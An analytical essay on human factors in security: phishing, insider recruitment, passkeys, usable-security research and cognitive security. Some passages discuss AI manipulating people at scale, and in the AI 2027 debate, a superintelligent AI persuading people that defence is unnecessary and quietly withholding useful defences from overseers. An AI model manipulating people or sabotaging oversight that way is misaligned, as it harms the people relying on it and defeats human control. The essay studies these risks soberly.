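# Should security strategy make people harder or easier to hack? The weakest-link argument applied to humans

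## What it means to hack a person, and what "harder" or "easier" would change

Information security is the practice of keeping attackers from reading, altering or disabling the things an organisation depends on. Its measures act on software, hardware and the people who use both. Securing people raises a problem that securing a server does not, because an organisation wants employees who listen, take advice and change their minds, and an attacker can exploit each of those habits.

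Suppose any one of a hundred employees at a company can approve a sensitive change, such as a new bank account for payments to its largest supplier. An attacker who wants those payments sent to his own account can look for a flaw in the approval software that lets a change through without anyone's consent. He can also steal a laptop, get into the server room, or get one of the employees to approve the change. The company can respond at each level. It can patch the software, lock up the machines and keep spares, or do something about the employees, which includes choosing, training and supervising them and deciding how much each of them may do alone.

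In *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) sorted attacks in much the same way, using a scheme he credits to Martin Libicki. Physical attacks target computers and wires, syntactic attacks target the operating logic of programs and networks, and semantic attacks target the way people assign meaning to content. His example of a semantic attack was a forged e-mail of August 2000, made to look as if it came from the company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. A press-release service posted it without checking, financial news services passed it on, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax. The forger needed a plausible message and a recipient who did not verify it. Schneier also noted that the biggest losers were investors with preprogrammed sell orders, so automated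 systems can cause the worst of the damage after a person is deceived.

### Three senses of the phrase

Hacking a person means getting them to act against their own or their organisation's interest through deception, pressure, bribery or a change of values. The effects can differ greatly in depth. *Hacking humans*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), distinguishes three effects an artificial intelligence might have on a person. The AI may convince, trick or force the person into one specific action. It may change the person's values, so that they prefer different outcomes. Or it may overwhelm the person's independence and turn them into a "weak subagent" of the AI. The list applies equally well to human attackers.

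In the company example, an employee hacked in the first sense approves the new account because she believes the supplier asked for it, and she would cancel it at once if somebody told her the truth. In the second sense, she knows the account is false and wants the payment to go there, perhaps because she has come to think the company deserves the loss. In the third, she uses her approval rights as the attacker would, so he hardly has to ask.

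Armstrong wanted the distinction because safeguards differ in how deep a hack they can withstand. In the comments under the post, he said that his proposal for using people as a "truth channel" would, given other precautions, withstand the first two kinds of hacking but not the third. Ordinary company safeguards have similar limits. Asking staff to report suspicious messages works against deception, since a deceived employee is still on the company's side and will report the message once she has doubts. It does little about an employee who hopes the fraud succeeds.

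His first sense is wider than the definition above. An AI that persuades someone by sound argument to do something sensible has also induced a specific action, but few people would call that a hack. Commenters raised the same problem, asking how this differs from what charismatic people have always done. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of persuasion partly by their power, so they accept a quiet twenty-minute talk but call twenty days of sleep deprivation brainwashing. He worried about an AI that could get the effect of the sleep deprivation through a quiet talk. A commenter called Han doubted that being a computer confers any special charisma, and neither side offered measurements.

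The comparison between minds and computers has since grown into a small field called cognitive security, which aims to protect people's ability to form beliefs and make decisions without manipulation. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, recommended a five-level model by K. Melton that runs from the senses up to culture. According to Melton, most successful manipulation happens at the second level, where the brain gives raw input a meaning before the person is aware of it, because a reaction can start there and skip deliberate thought. An employee who approves a request because it looks like the last forty would be an example. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, and another objected that finding and repairing people's cognitive weaknesses comes close to manipulating them. The second objection applies to any defender, since a programme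 that changes how staff react to messages is also a way of influencing them.

### The ordinary routes

An attacker who wants a single approval needs only the first of Armstrong's results. He can get it in four common ways, though one hardly involves influencing anybody.

The most familiar way to hack a person is deception. Social engineering means attacking a system by deceiving or pressuring the people in it, and phishing is social engineering by message. The attacker might pose as a supplier's accountant, or as the company's finance director in a hurry. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* (2026) describes several newer forms, including calls to a help desk in an employee's name, login prompts repeated until a tired employee accepts one, and kits that sit between the victim and the real login page and copy the password and session as the victim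 logs in.

An attacker with stolen credentials can approve the change himself under an employee's name, without talking to anyone. Malicious software collects saved passwords and session cookies from infected machines. Criminals bundle these into logs and sell them to brokers, who then sell access to company systems. The employee may have done nothing more than reuse a password. Help Net Security, reporting on work by the threat-intelligence firm Intel 471, therefore separates negligent insiders from manipulated and malicious ones, and ranks negligence as the most likely source of most of the risk to cloud services. Negligence doesn't fit the definition of hacking a person, but a company that plans only for gullible or disloyal staff will miss it.

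Bribery has an organised market. Pogorelec (2026), in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, summarises an Intel 471 study of 85 records of insider dealing, 45 of them recruitment attempts. The services on offer included transaction approvals, which the attacker in the running case wants. Recruiters proposed payment per action or a share of the proceeds, sometimes with escrow so that neither side had to trust the other. The sample shows what is traded but not how often employees accept. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* cites a separate report by the security firm TrendAI, in which one buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information.

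Coercion is harder to use than films suggest. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal of intelligence studies, Burkett reviews the traditional reasons people spy: money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. He writes that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are angry, do just enough to avoid punishment, and may turn on the officer who runs them. This is a practitioner's judgement about agents who must serve for years, so it applies less to an attacker who needs one click, although a blackmailed employee still has a strong motive to go to her employer or the police.

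Ideology leads towards Armstrong's second sense. Burkett cites Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and drew no pay beyond her government salary. One route can also lead into another. When the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985, he meant to sell some information once, for $50,000. A KGB officer there paid him, made no threats, and talked about how to keep him safe, until Ames took out a notepad and wrote down the names of people who might expose him. He went on spying for nine years.

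### Four quantities behind "harder to hack"

A company that resolves to make its staff harder to hack has not yet said what it will change. There are at least four candidates:

- the success rate, *s*, which is the chance that one attempt on one person works;
- the exposure rate, *d*, which is the chance that someone notices and reports a failed attempt, which ends the attack;
- the damage that one compromised person can do;
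- the person's openness to true and useful messages.

Hardening in the strict sense means lowering *s*. The other quantities can move with it, against it or not at all.

Openness needs the most explanation because it can look like gullibility. Armstrong remarked in the comments that if an AI can, under some condition, convince any human of any belief, the process is unlikely to track the truth. Similarly, an employee who approves every request or rejects every request isn't open, because the content of the request makes no difference to her. The company wants discrimination, the ability to tell true messages from false ones. Caution, the readiness to reject any message, is easier to produce, and an observer can easily confuse the two because both reduce the number of frauds that get through.

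A real attack illustrates all four quantities. In July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet-security company Cloudflare received text messages in less than a minute, with a link to a copy of its login page (Cloudflare, 2022). The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords, so *s* was at most about 4 per cent if success means getting a password, and zero if it means getting into the company's systems. The fake page also asked for the one-time codes that many companies use as a second check, and would have relayed them to the attackers before they expired, but Cloudflare uses physical security keys that respond only to the genuine site. The keys made a password alone worth little, which limited the harm from the employees' mistake.

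The first reports reached the security team within about a minute, and eight minutes later a warning went to all staff. Cloudflare encourages employees to report anything odd, and more than 90 per cent of the reports turn out to be harmless, so keeping *d* high takes up the security team's time. Employees can report a doubtful message without rejecting it, so this kind of vigilance reduces openness less than a habit of refusal would. The company did not reprimand the three who fell for the message. All this is Cloudflare's own account, and the company sells several of the products it credits, though the keys came from another vendor.

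Restricting employees' permissions does not necessarily confine the damage to what those employees can access. Fortune (2025) reported that criminals bribed customer-service agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to steal user data, then demanded $20 million. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, Coinbase told customers that its monitoring had detected the improper access and that the people involved could not reach passwords or private keys. They could reach names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories. Coinbase explained that attackers want such details so that they sound credible when they ask customers to move their funds. The insiders could not take the money themselves, but the data they stole could raise *s* for later attempts on customers. Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune.

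In the company with a hundred approvers, almost any measure changes more than one quantity. Suppose management threatens to discipline anyone who approves a fraudulent request. Staff may read requests more carefully, which lowers *s*, but they may also keep quiet about mistakes and near misses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against punishment in *Avoiding phishing attacks* (2018) because it discourages reporting and can make people so fearful that they spend excessive time on every e-mail. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, also warns that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report quickly, if at all. So *d* falls, openness probably falls too, and an attacker who fails with one employee can more safely try the next.

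Or suppose the company tells staff to refuse every change of bank details that arrives by message. Phishing for that approval then almost stops working, but suppliers do sometimes change banks, and their genuine requests are refused too. Requiring staff to telephone the supplier on a number already on file would help them tell genuine requests from false ones, but it would add some minutes to each request. Mail filters present the same choice before a message reaches staff. The NCSC notes that loose rules leave users with a pile of suspicious mail and strict ones lose legitimate messages.

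Two-person approval, which requires two people to consent to an action, mainly limits damage, because one deceived or bribed employee can no longer redirect the payments alone. It also gives a second person the chance to notice the attack. But each approver may check less carefully because the other is there. That would raise *s* for each individual, though the company as a whole may still be safer. A manager who looked only at individual mistakes would then conclude that the rule had made people easier to hack.

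### The weakest-link rule and four positions

The weakest-link rule is the claim that a system is only as secure as its easiest attack path. An attack path is a sequence of steps, through machines or people, that takes an attacker to the goal. The rule restates the proverb about a chain and its weakest link, which SecurityWeek's *The Weakest Link is the Human Link* quotes from William James. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defense Mechanisms* (Heartfield and Loukas, 2015) gives the usual reason for applying the rule to people, which is that an attacker who can manipulate a user into revealing a password gets around even the strongest technical protection. Under this rule, the company would be only as secure as the most gullible or most bribable of its hundred approvers. Whether that conclusion holds depends partly on whether failed attempts expose the attacker.

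Four positions compete over what a defender should do:

- People are often the weakest link, as Schneier puts it in O'Reilly's *The Human Factor*, and the defender should therefore make them harder to hack.
- Blaming people is a mistake, a view that New America's *The Real “Weakest Link” In Security Isn’t What You Think* (2016) represents, and the defender should change the system so that one person's error or betrayal does little harm.
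- People are hard to compromise reliably, because an attacker can seldom count on a chosen person to comply and keep quiet, and the defender should not assume that they are the weak link.
- People should stay easy to influence, at least in some respects, because the openness that lets an attacker in also lets in warnings, corrections and good arguments.

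## The case for making people harder to hack

In the chapter on the human factor in *Secrets and Lies* (2000), Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine a flawless computer system, with strong cryptography and secure hardware, software and networks. To be useful, the system must still interact with users, and Schneier considered that interaction the biggest risk of all. He used to tell clients that he could protect their data almost perfectly, and that only the interaction between data and people would be a problem. Later he told them that "the networks are lousy, and the people are abysmal". He considered people a risk because they believe what computers tell them, don't understand computers or risks, and want to get their work done.

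The thought experiment shows that perfect machines would not be enough. It doesn't show that people are the weakest part of a real system, whose machines also have plenty of flaws, or that anyone can make people more secure. Schneier adds that what he learned about securing computers and networks didn't help him with people. The position therefore combines two claims, that people are the easiest way into a system and that making them harder to hack is the best response. Most of what its supporters have written supports the first.

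### Why safer software sends attackers to people

A thief who wants to steal supplier payments from a company with a hundred approvers will use whichever method is quickest. If breaking the approval software would take him a month and deceiving an employee would take a week, he will try the employee. If breaking the software would take only two days, he will attack the software instead until the company fixes it. Better software can therefore increase the number of attacks on employees, even if they are no more gullible than before.

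Aaron Brantly, in *AI's Wetware Problem*, applies this reasoning to AI ("wetware" is his word for the people in a system). AI helps defenders find flaws in code and hardware, which makes attacking people more attractive by comparison. It also reduces the effort those attacks take. Criminals used to choose between mass phishing, which took little effort but seldom worked, and spear-phishing, which worked much better but took time because they had to research each target and write to them individually. With a language model and a stock of leaked personal data, they can now send everyone something close to a researched message.

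Brantly also states that wetware (people) accounts for more than 90 per cent of successful breaches. He gives no source, and even if the figure is right, it would not prove that people are the weakest link, because a careless employee can be one step in an attack that depended mostly on bad software.

The economic argument depends on software getting safer. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, expected that software companies would eventually run flaw-finding AI on their own code before release, and that vulnerabilities might disappear. He warned that the transition would be dangerous, because attackers would use the same tools on old code that nobody could patch. Such tools now exist. Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein, in *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard*, report Anthropic's announcement that its then-unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities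 in critical software. Writing about the same model, Schneier still expected much more secure software in the long run, but he noted that many systems never receive patches and that exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing one. For some years, then, AI may lower the price of attacks on software as well as on people, which would give attackers less reason to switch to people. The economic argument works better as a forecast for the period after that.

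### What AI adds

In his 2021 essay, Schneier treats the brain as another system with exploitable shortcuts. It evolved for life in small family groups in the East African highlands and is less suited to New York or Delhi. Machines can also exploit its habits of trust. He describes a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot was designed to guide 26 people through a building badly. In a simulated emergency moments later, all 26 followed the robot's directions. When it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit, most obeyed, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. The study was small and the emergency was staged, but the participants had just seen the robot perform badly, which is stronger evidence of a risk than most security warnings provide.

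Schneier worries that an AI system could adapt a story to each of millions of people, though he does not think that persuasion by an AI is inherently worse than persuasion by a person. A con artist can already adapt a story to one victim, and an advertiser can send the same story to millions. He cites researchers who used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments to an American government consultation on Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme. Administrators accepted the comments as the concerns of real people until the researchers identified them and asked for their removal. In the company, an attacker could send each of the hundred approvers a message about her own suppliers for little more than the cost of sending one message to all of them.

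He is much less confident about defending minds than about defending code. He asks whether people could use AI to monitor their interactions and warn them of manipulation, but says nobody knows enough to predict this.

*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a 2023 forum post, takes the comparison with software further. It argues that an attacker can find flaws in the mind without understanding the mind. A social-media platform shows different combinations of posts to millions of people and records their reactions, down to how fast they scroll. A multi-armed bandit algorithm then tries many combinations and shifts towards those that, by these measurements, best move people in the desired direction. The platform could find a technique this way that no psychologist had thought of. The post compares this to a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time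 to fix it.

Its main example is the "clown attack" of the title, in which an attacker makes low-status people the most visible advocates of an idea so that everyone else avoids it for fear of resembling them. The post gives more than 70 per cent confidence that clown attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately, and more than 90 per cent that the brain is highly vulnerable to them. The evidence does not justify this much confidence. The post concedes that a clown attack is very hard to tell from noise, since foolish people take up ideas without anyone arranging it, and that only the largest technology companies and intelligence agencies have the data for the search it describes. It instead argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks our minds are safe.

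One critic rejected the analogy between hacking computers and hacking people. He argued that a zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker total control, whereas junk food, which exploits the appetite in a similar way, makes a person eat perhaps 5 per cent more. The reply was that religions, political parties and nations have influenced their followers far more than that without any secret technique. That is true, but they work on people for years and through everybody those people know, so their influence is weak evidence of what a news feed could do.

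Statistical search also suits some attackers better than others. A platform can test thousands of variants because a failed one does it almost no harm and nobody reports it. The attacker who wants the supplier payments has only a hundred approvers to experiment on, and any failure may alert the company. He would do best to perfect the message on other companies' staff first.

Ginis and Klein make a similar case that doesn't involve secret agencies. They describe clickbait, scams and A/B testing (showing people different versions of a page to see which works) as "brute-force attacks on the human mind", comparable to guessing passwords until one fits. They expect newer systems to predict which message will work on whom, and why. Anthropic stated that it had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ginis and Klein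 infer that models will become persuasive in the same way, which is plausible but remains an analogy. They also point out that the comparison with software fails in one respect, because a mind has no intended function against which to judge misuse. This makes it harder to separate exploitation from legitimate persuasion. A person whose belief has shifted also usually finds a justification for it afterwards, if she notices the change at all. The exposure rate *d* used for the company could therefore be close to zero for attacks on belief, even where staff report fraudulent invoices promptly.

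### Cognitive security as a research programme

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, proposes a programme of work on cognitive security, which he defines as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". AI could weaken it by becoming very persuasive, leading people to lose touch with reality, or becoming effective at blackmail and deception. He argues that some of this is already happening, citing language models that match people at political persuasion and reports of delusions after long conversations with chatbots, including in people with no history of mental illness. He also cites a fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where criminals used live deepfaked video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff on a call. A finance employee then sent them $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

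The Arup case shows that a normal professional can believe a good forgery, and the employee would presumably have refused if he had known who was on the call. The reports of delusions describe something closer to a change in the whole person, but they cannot show how common such changes are or how often the chatbot caused them. Steinhardt acknowledges that many current victims were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. He expects the group to widen as AI improves, in the worst case to everyone. Governments seeking control, developers seeking engagement and advertisers seeking sales all have reasons to exploit any weakness that appears.

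He proposes testing how AI systems affect people's psychology over short and long periods. Using simulated people would make it practical to run these tests often, and large studies of real people would show whether the simulations were accurate. His policy proposals are independent evaluations, more openness about how companies train their models and how the models behave in long conversations, and clearer liability for harm.

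Readers of the essay raised the serious objection that a model that accurately predicts how AI affects people can also be used to influence them with AI. The reply in the discussion was that the simulations would cover only short-term effects, which a large company could already optimise by experimenting on its own users, and that outside evaluators, who have no such users, would gain more from the simulations than the company would. This is a fair answer for large companies, but a fraudster has no users to experiment on either, so he would benefit for the same reason as the evaluators.

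Another reader objected to the definition because people do not control their beliefs. He argued that they only influence them, as do teachers, friends and advertisers, and that they benefit from having others challenge what they think. He proposed that people should know about, and consent to, content designed to change their beliefs. This is also a better test for the company, since an employee who accepts a colleague's correction has lost some control over her beliefs without being hacked. *Rethinking cognitive security*, by the Stanford-based Cognitive Security Task Force, considered framings closer to this one, including cognitive liberty and mental privacy. The task force kept the word "security" because it best captured the danger of people building such technologies with malicious aims.

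### From the easiest path to the best remedy

A company could accept all of this and still spend its money elsewhere, because the weakest part of a system may also be the most expensive to strengthen. At Cloudflare, people were the easiest way to get a password, but security keys still stopped the attack. Anyone who argues that hardening people is the *best* remedy would have to show that spending a given sum on staff reduces losses more than spending it on keys or permissions.

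The best argument for making people harder to hack is that some human judgements have no technical substitute. A security key cannot detect whether a voter has been misled, for example. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the point more widely in *My response to AI 2027*, which answers a scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes control of the world and kills everyone. He argues that better defences against disease and computer intrusion could make such an attack much less likely to succeed. But people have to want those defences, and the AI might first convince enough of them that defence is unnecessary and that anyone working on it is a criminal. If so, every other protection depends on people's ability to resist persuasion.

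Buterin's main remedy is an AI assistant that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person. He gives Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone, as an early example. Such tools can check links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He thinks the assistant could be slightly less capable than the persuader, because it adds to the user's own judgement. He also favours a more fragmented information system, in which no single channel reaches everybody. Universal adoption would be slow, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and people who make important decisions in companies.

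Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, posted the reply for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) and objected that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that the best AIs would all belong to one coalition and could quietly fail to produce any defence that mattered. Tom Davidson thought this would be risky for the AIs, because employees could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects, compare that list with the AIs' own, and treat a conspicuous omission as evidence against them. Kokotajlo doubted that an omission would ever look conspicuous enough to unite people behind a shutdown.

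All of that assumes superintelligent systems that nobody controls. An app that compares a supplier's message with the bank details on file can be useful even if no such systems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection in the same discussion applies to the present. He asked why, if defence naturally keeps pace, nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before they needed one. The Georgia robot experiment also suggests a weakness in simple assistants. People who follow a bad guide into a dark room may trust a mistaken assistant too, and an attacker who learns to fool the assistant can then fool everyone who relies on it.

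Companies can also take more familiar measures, such as training staff to recognise tricks and making it a habit to verify unusual requests through another channel, such as the telephone number on file. Training works only if people resist a technique once they know about it. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* asserts this of its own example, but only trials can establish it. Ginis and Klein suggest that individuals keep a record of how their beliefs change, and spend time with people who think differently but share their standards of evidence. They call such habits necessary but far from sufficient.

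They would therefore add a public registry of manipulation techniques, modelled on the databases of software flaws, and tests of models' flattery and persuasive power before wide release. Brantly wants governments to consider what personal data AI systems may take in and how they may use it. These measures, like most of Steinhardt's, would reduce the number or force of manipulation attempts without making people any harder to manipulate. Someone who believes that people are the easiest target can therefore conclude that the law should restrain the companies whose products influence them. But such rules restrain only the developers who obey them. A criminal running an openly available model on his own computer would escape most of them, and the company receiving his messages would still have to rely on training, verification and screening.

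## The case for changing the system instead of the people

Training and verification rules give employees more to do. Since the late 1990s, researchers in usable security, the study of how people cope with security measures, have argued that companies already ask too much of their employees. These researchers mostly accept that attackers get in through people, but they would change any task that sensible employees regularly fail.

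### Why employees broke the password rules

The early research was about passwords. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people in depth. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. One said they couldn't remember the new password the company forced on them every month. Another thought a wife's maiden name would be hard for a stranger to guess. Security departments had told employees as little as possible, on the theory that secrecy helps security, so employees had to make up their own rules. Adams and Sasse found that most employees cared about security when they could see a need for it.

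Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, studied the same problem at BT, the British telecommunications company. BT's security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless repeat offenders, whom they defined as employees asking for six or more resets a month. Six months of help-desk logs showed that other users accounted for 91.7 per cent of resets. Sasse and her colleagues concluded that over 90 per cent of users cannot cope with passwords, which doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users. The figure does show that BT could not have solved the problem by disciplining the repeat offenders. The 144 employees who answered a questionnaire had an average of 16 passwords each. People who failed to log in had seldom forgotten everything, and often typed an old password or one for a different system.

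One of the paper's examples is a social engineering attack in which a hacker phones employees, says he is from IT support and asks for their passwords. The company's real IT staff often ask for passwords too, because many computers have no administrator account. An employee can't tell the two calls apart, and if she refuses both, her computer doesn't get repaired. If the company sets up administrator accounts and IT staff stop asking for passwords, any such request is fraudulent. The success rate *s* then falls without employees becoming more suspicious of their colleagues.

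Sasse and her co-authors wanted to keep discipline. They proposed that after a break-in through someone's account, the company should investigate that person's past behaviour and punish any lapses, even those that had not caused the break-in. Their proposal conflicts with the NCSC's advice against punishment.

### The price of a minute's attention

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Suppose following some advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and the attack does harm *H*. The advice is worth Δ*p* × *H* a year, and it does more harm than good if following it is a greater burden than that. Herley's example is an attack that catches 1 per cent of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Advice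 that stopped it completely would save the average user six minutes a year, so following it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a second a day.

For phishing, he divided an estimated $60 million in annual American losses among 180 million adults online. This came to 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' work a year at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If everyone spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses. Banks also appeared to absorb most of those losses, so customers had even less reason to make the effort.

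Criminals took the $60 million while some users were already being careful, so the figure doesn't measure how much they would take if everybody stopped. The average also hides the difference between someone shopping online and an employee who can redirect her company's payments.

Herley's test is still useful for such a company. If each of the hundred approvers spends a minute a day checking the addresses of links, the checking takes about 383 hours over 230 working days. If the company instead phones the supplier about every change of bank details, at five minutes a call and 200 changes a year, the calls take about 17 hours. They also focus effort on the requests an attacker needs the company to accept. Herley wanted security designers to ask for a minute of people's time only when they absolutely had to.

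### Supporting people or bypassing them

Herley wrote in *More is Not the Answer* (2016) that the need to design security around what users can do was no longer controversial. The disagreement was about how much designers should leave to users at all.

Schneier considered people the biggest risk in 2000. He did not become more optimistic about them, but he stopped looking to them for the remedy. In *Blaming The User Is Easy* (2009), he wrote that security systems that need users to do the right thing "are doomed to fail". He also noted that blaming users can be profitable, as when British banks saved money by holding customers responsible for card fraud. In *Stop Trying to Fix the User* (2016), he criticised experiments in which researchers scatter USB sticks around an office to see who will plug them in, because he would rather ask why plugging one in is dangerous.

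He had the same complaint about security warnings. People have seen so many pointless ones that they click just to dismiss them, and someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day could form the same habit. Herley had examined the warnings that browsers show when a website's security certificate is faulty, and knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Schneier preferred measures that need no decision from the user, such as updates that install themselves and sandboxes, which stop a malicious program from reaching the rest of the computer.

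Josephine Wolff argued in Slate (2016) that when so many people fall for phishing or choose weak passwords, the technology is failing them. She was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* column whose headline proposed eliminating the human factor. Designers could give people tools that flag e-mail from strangers and isolate newly downloaded programs. She admitted that an engineer who thought users were idiots might build much the same mail filters, and she was not certain that the attitude mattered, but she worried that such an engineer would understand people too little to help them.

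Wolff wanted technology to support people's decisions, whereas Schneier wrote in the full title of his 2009 essay that it is better to bypass users. In the company, a bypass might be software that rejects every bank account missing from a verified register. A supporting tool would show the approver that the account is new and that the sender has never written to her before, then let her decide. The bypass protects better against a persuasive fraudster, but the supporting tool is better when a supplier has a real emergency that the software's designers did not foresee.

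Zimmermann and Renaud (2019), in *Moving from a “Human-as-Problem” to a “Human-as-Solution” Cybersecurity Mindset*, extended Wolff's argument. They reviewed the cybersecurity policies of five governments, the reports of five security companies and statements by hackers. Almost all of the 18 problems they identified concerned people in some way, and the usual responses were to automate people out of the system, train them or constrain them with rules. Zimmermann and Renaud pointed out that safety researchers once blamed most accidents on individual error, but later found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had remarkably few accidents, partly because staff could adapt to unexpected conditions and report mistakes without fear. They therefore want companies to study what employees do right, including how they spot attacks.

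The comparison with safety is limited because nobody is trying to cause accidents on an aircraft carrier, whereas an attacker who fails with one employee can try another. In a normal organisation, 78 per cent of employees do not fall for a single phishing message all year, according to a report by Verizon, the American telecommunications company, cited in the paper. At that rate, 22 of the hundred approvers would fall for at least one. The figure is more encouraging for the exposure rate *d*, since the other 78 could raise the alarm.

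An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. New America cites the American retailer Target, whose security team ignored alarms about an intrusion, partly because it received so many. The team needed a system that put the serious alarms first, and more reminders to be vigilant would have done little to help.

### A login that a deceived user cannot give away

People are bad at checking whether a login page is genuine, which software does well. Herley traced how the advice to users grew. Experts first told users to distrust addresses made up of numbers, so attackers registered names that looked right, such as PayPal with the digit 1 in place of the last letter. Users learned to look for those, and attackers began putting PayPal's full address at the front of a longer address that they controlled. Meanwhile, Bank of Ireland ran its online banking at an address that did not contain the bank's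 name. Careful users could therefore spot some fake addresses without ever being sure that an address was genuine.

With a passkey, the browser makes this comparison. A passkey consists of two mathematically linked keys, which the user's phone, computer or security key creates when she registers with a website. The site receives the public key. The private key stays on her device or in an encrypted store shared between her devices, and she never sees it. The device files the passkey under the site's domain, the part of the address that identifies who controls it. Logging in then takes four steps:

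1. The site sends the browser a long random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks which domain the page really belongs to and looks for a passkey filed under it.
3. The user unlocks the passkey, usually with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address of the page.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

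Suppose an attacker sends one of the approvers to a perfect copy of the company's login page. If she enters a password and a one-time code, he can relay both to the real page. He can't do this with a passkey, because her browser won't use one that belongs to another domain, even if he passes along a fresh challenge from the real site. Any signature the browser did produce would include the false address, so the real site would reject it.

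Even if the approver is convinced by the page and eager to help, she can't type the private key into it or read it out over the phone, because she doesn't know the key. Cloudflare's security keys stopped the 2022 attack in the same way.

The protection covers only the login. Malware on the approver's computer can copy the session cookie that keeps her logged in. If the site still accepts a password as an alternative, the attacker's page can collect that instead. She can also log in properly, then believe a forged letter from a supplier and approve the new account.

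Least privilege limits what an attacker can do in those cases. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* defines it as giving users access only to the information they need for their task, so that only the personnel department can open personnel files, for example. The company could apply the same principle to actions by asking whether ten approvers would be enough instead of a hundred, and whether those ten also need the right to add new suppliers. Two-person approval would restrict each approver further.

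These restrictions can backfire if they interfere with work. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* warns that employees who can't use USB sticks or receive outside attachments may send confidential files through their private e-mail. If the ten approvers are often away, somebody will probably borrow one of their accounts.

### The attack moves to the help desk

Every secure login needs a way back in for people who have lost their phone or broken their laptop, so someone must be able to reset an account and register a new passkey. An attacker who can't get anything useful from the approver can call the person who handles resets and pretend to be her. If he succeeds, he gets a passkey that works on the real site, which is more than he would have got by stealing her password.

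*The Weakest Link in Cyber Systems Wears Spectacles* (Nicol, 2019) supports its claim that people are the weakest link with the example of a help-desk employee who, eager to help, resets a password for an impostor. Some of Nicol's other examples better support the opposing view. When a manager buys webcams with built-in passwords that nobody can change, the manufacturer seems more at fault than the manager. The help-desk case is harder to explain away, because the job consists of helping people who can't prove who they are in the usual way.

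Usable-security research has paid little attention to the experts who build and run systems. *Human Factors in Security Research* (Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues, 2021) found 557 papers on human factors at major conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 48 of them, or 8.6 per cent, studied these experts, among whom it counts help-desk staff. The rest studied ordinary users.

The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer shows how much damage can follow an impersonation. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers entered the company's systems on 17 April through a "sophisticated impersonation" of one of its third-party users, and that the company detected them two days later (Claims Journal, *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation*, 2025). The company suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks (Claims Journal,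 *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says*, 2025). Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary hearings, puts the estimated loss at £300 million.

Norman's description fits a call to a help desk, but it also fits other frauds, because it doesn't say whom the attackers deceived or what that person gave them. If they did obtain a reset, passkeys on every account would not have kept them out, so the case is a warning against relying on a better login alone. It less clearly supports making help-desk staff harder to deceive, since the cost also depended on how far the attackers could go once inside and how quickly the company could rebuild. Those are features of the system, and they would have mattered just as much if the attackers had come in through a software flaw.

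One case also can't show how common such attacks are. Norman told the committee that he had reason to believe two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. He wanted the law to require companies to report such attacks. Until they do, published cases are a poor guide to how often attackers get in by impersonating someone.

Supporters of changing the system can reply that account recovery is part of the system. A company can redesign recovery on the same principle as the passkey, so that a help-desk employee who believes an impostor still can't give him the account. Approvers could register two passkeys on their first day and keep one at home, which would make most help-desk calls unnecessary. For the remaining calls, the software could block a new device until the employee's manager, contacted through the company directory,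 confirmed the request or the employee came to the office. It could also alert the employee's other devices and delay activating the new passkey for a few hours, which would raise *d* by giving the real employee time to object. After a reset, it could block the account from approving payments for a few days.

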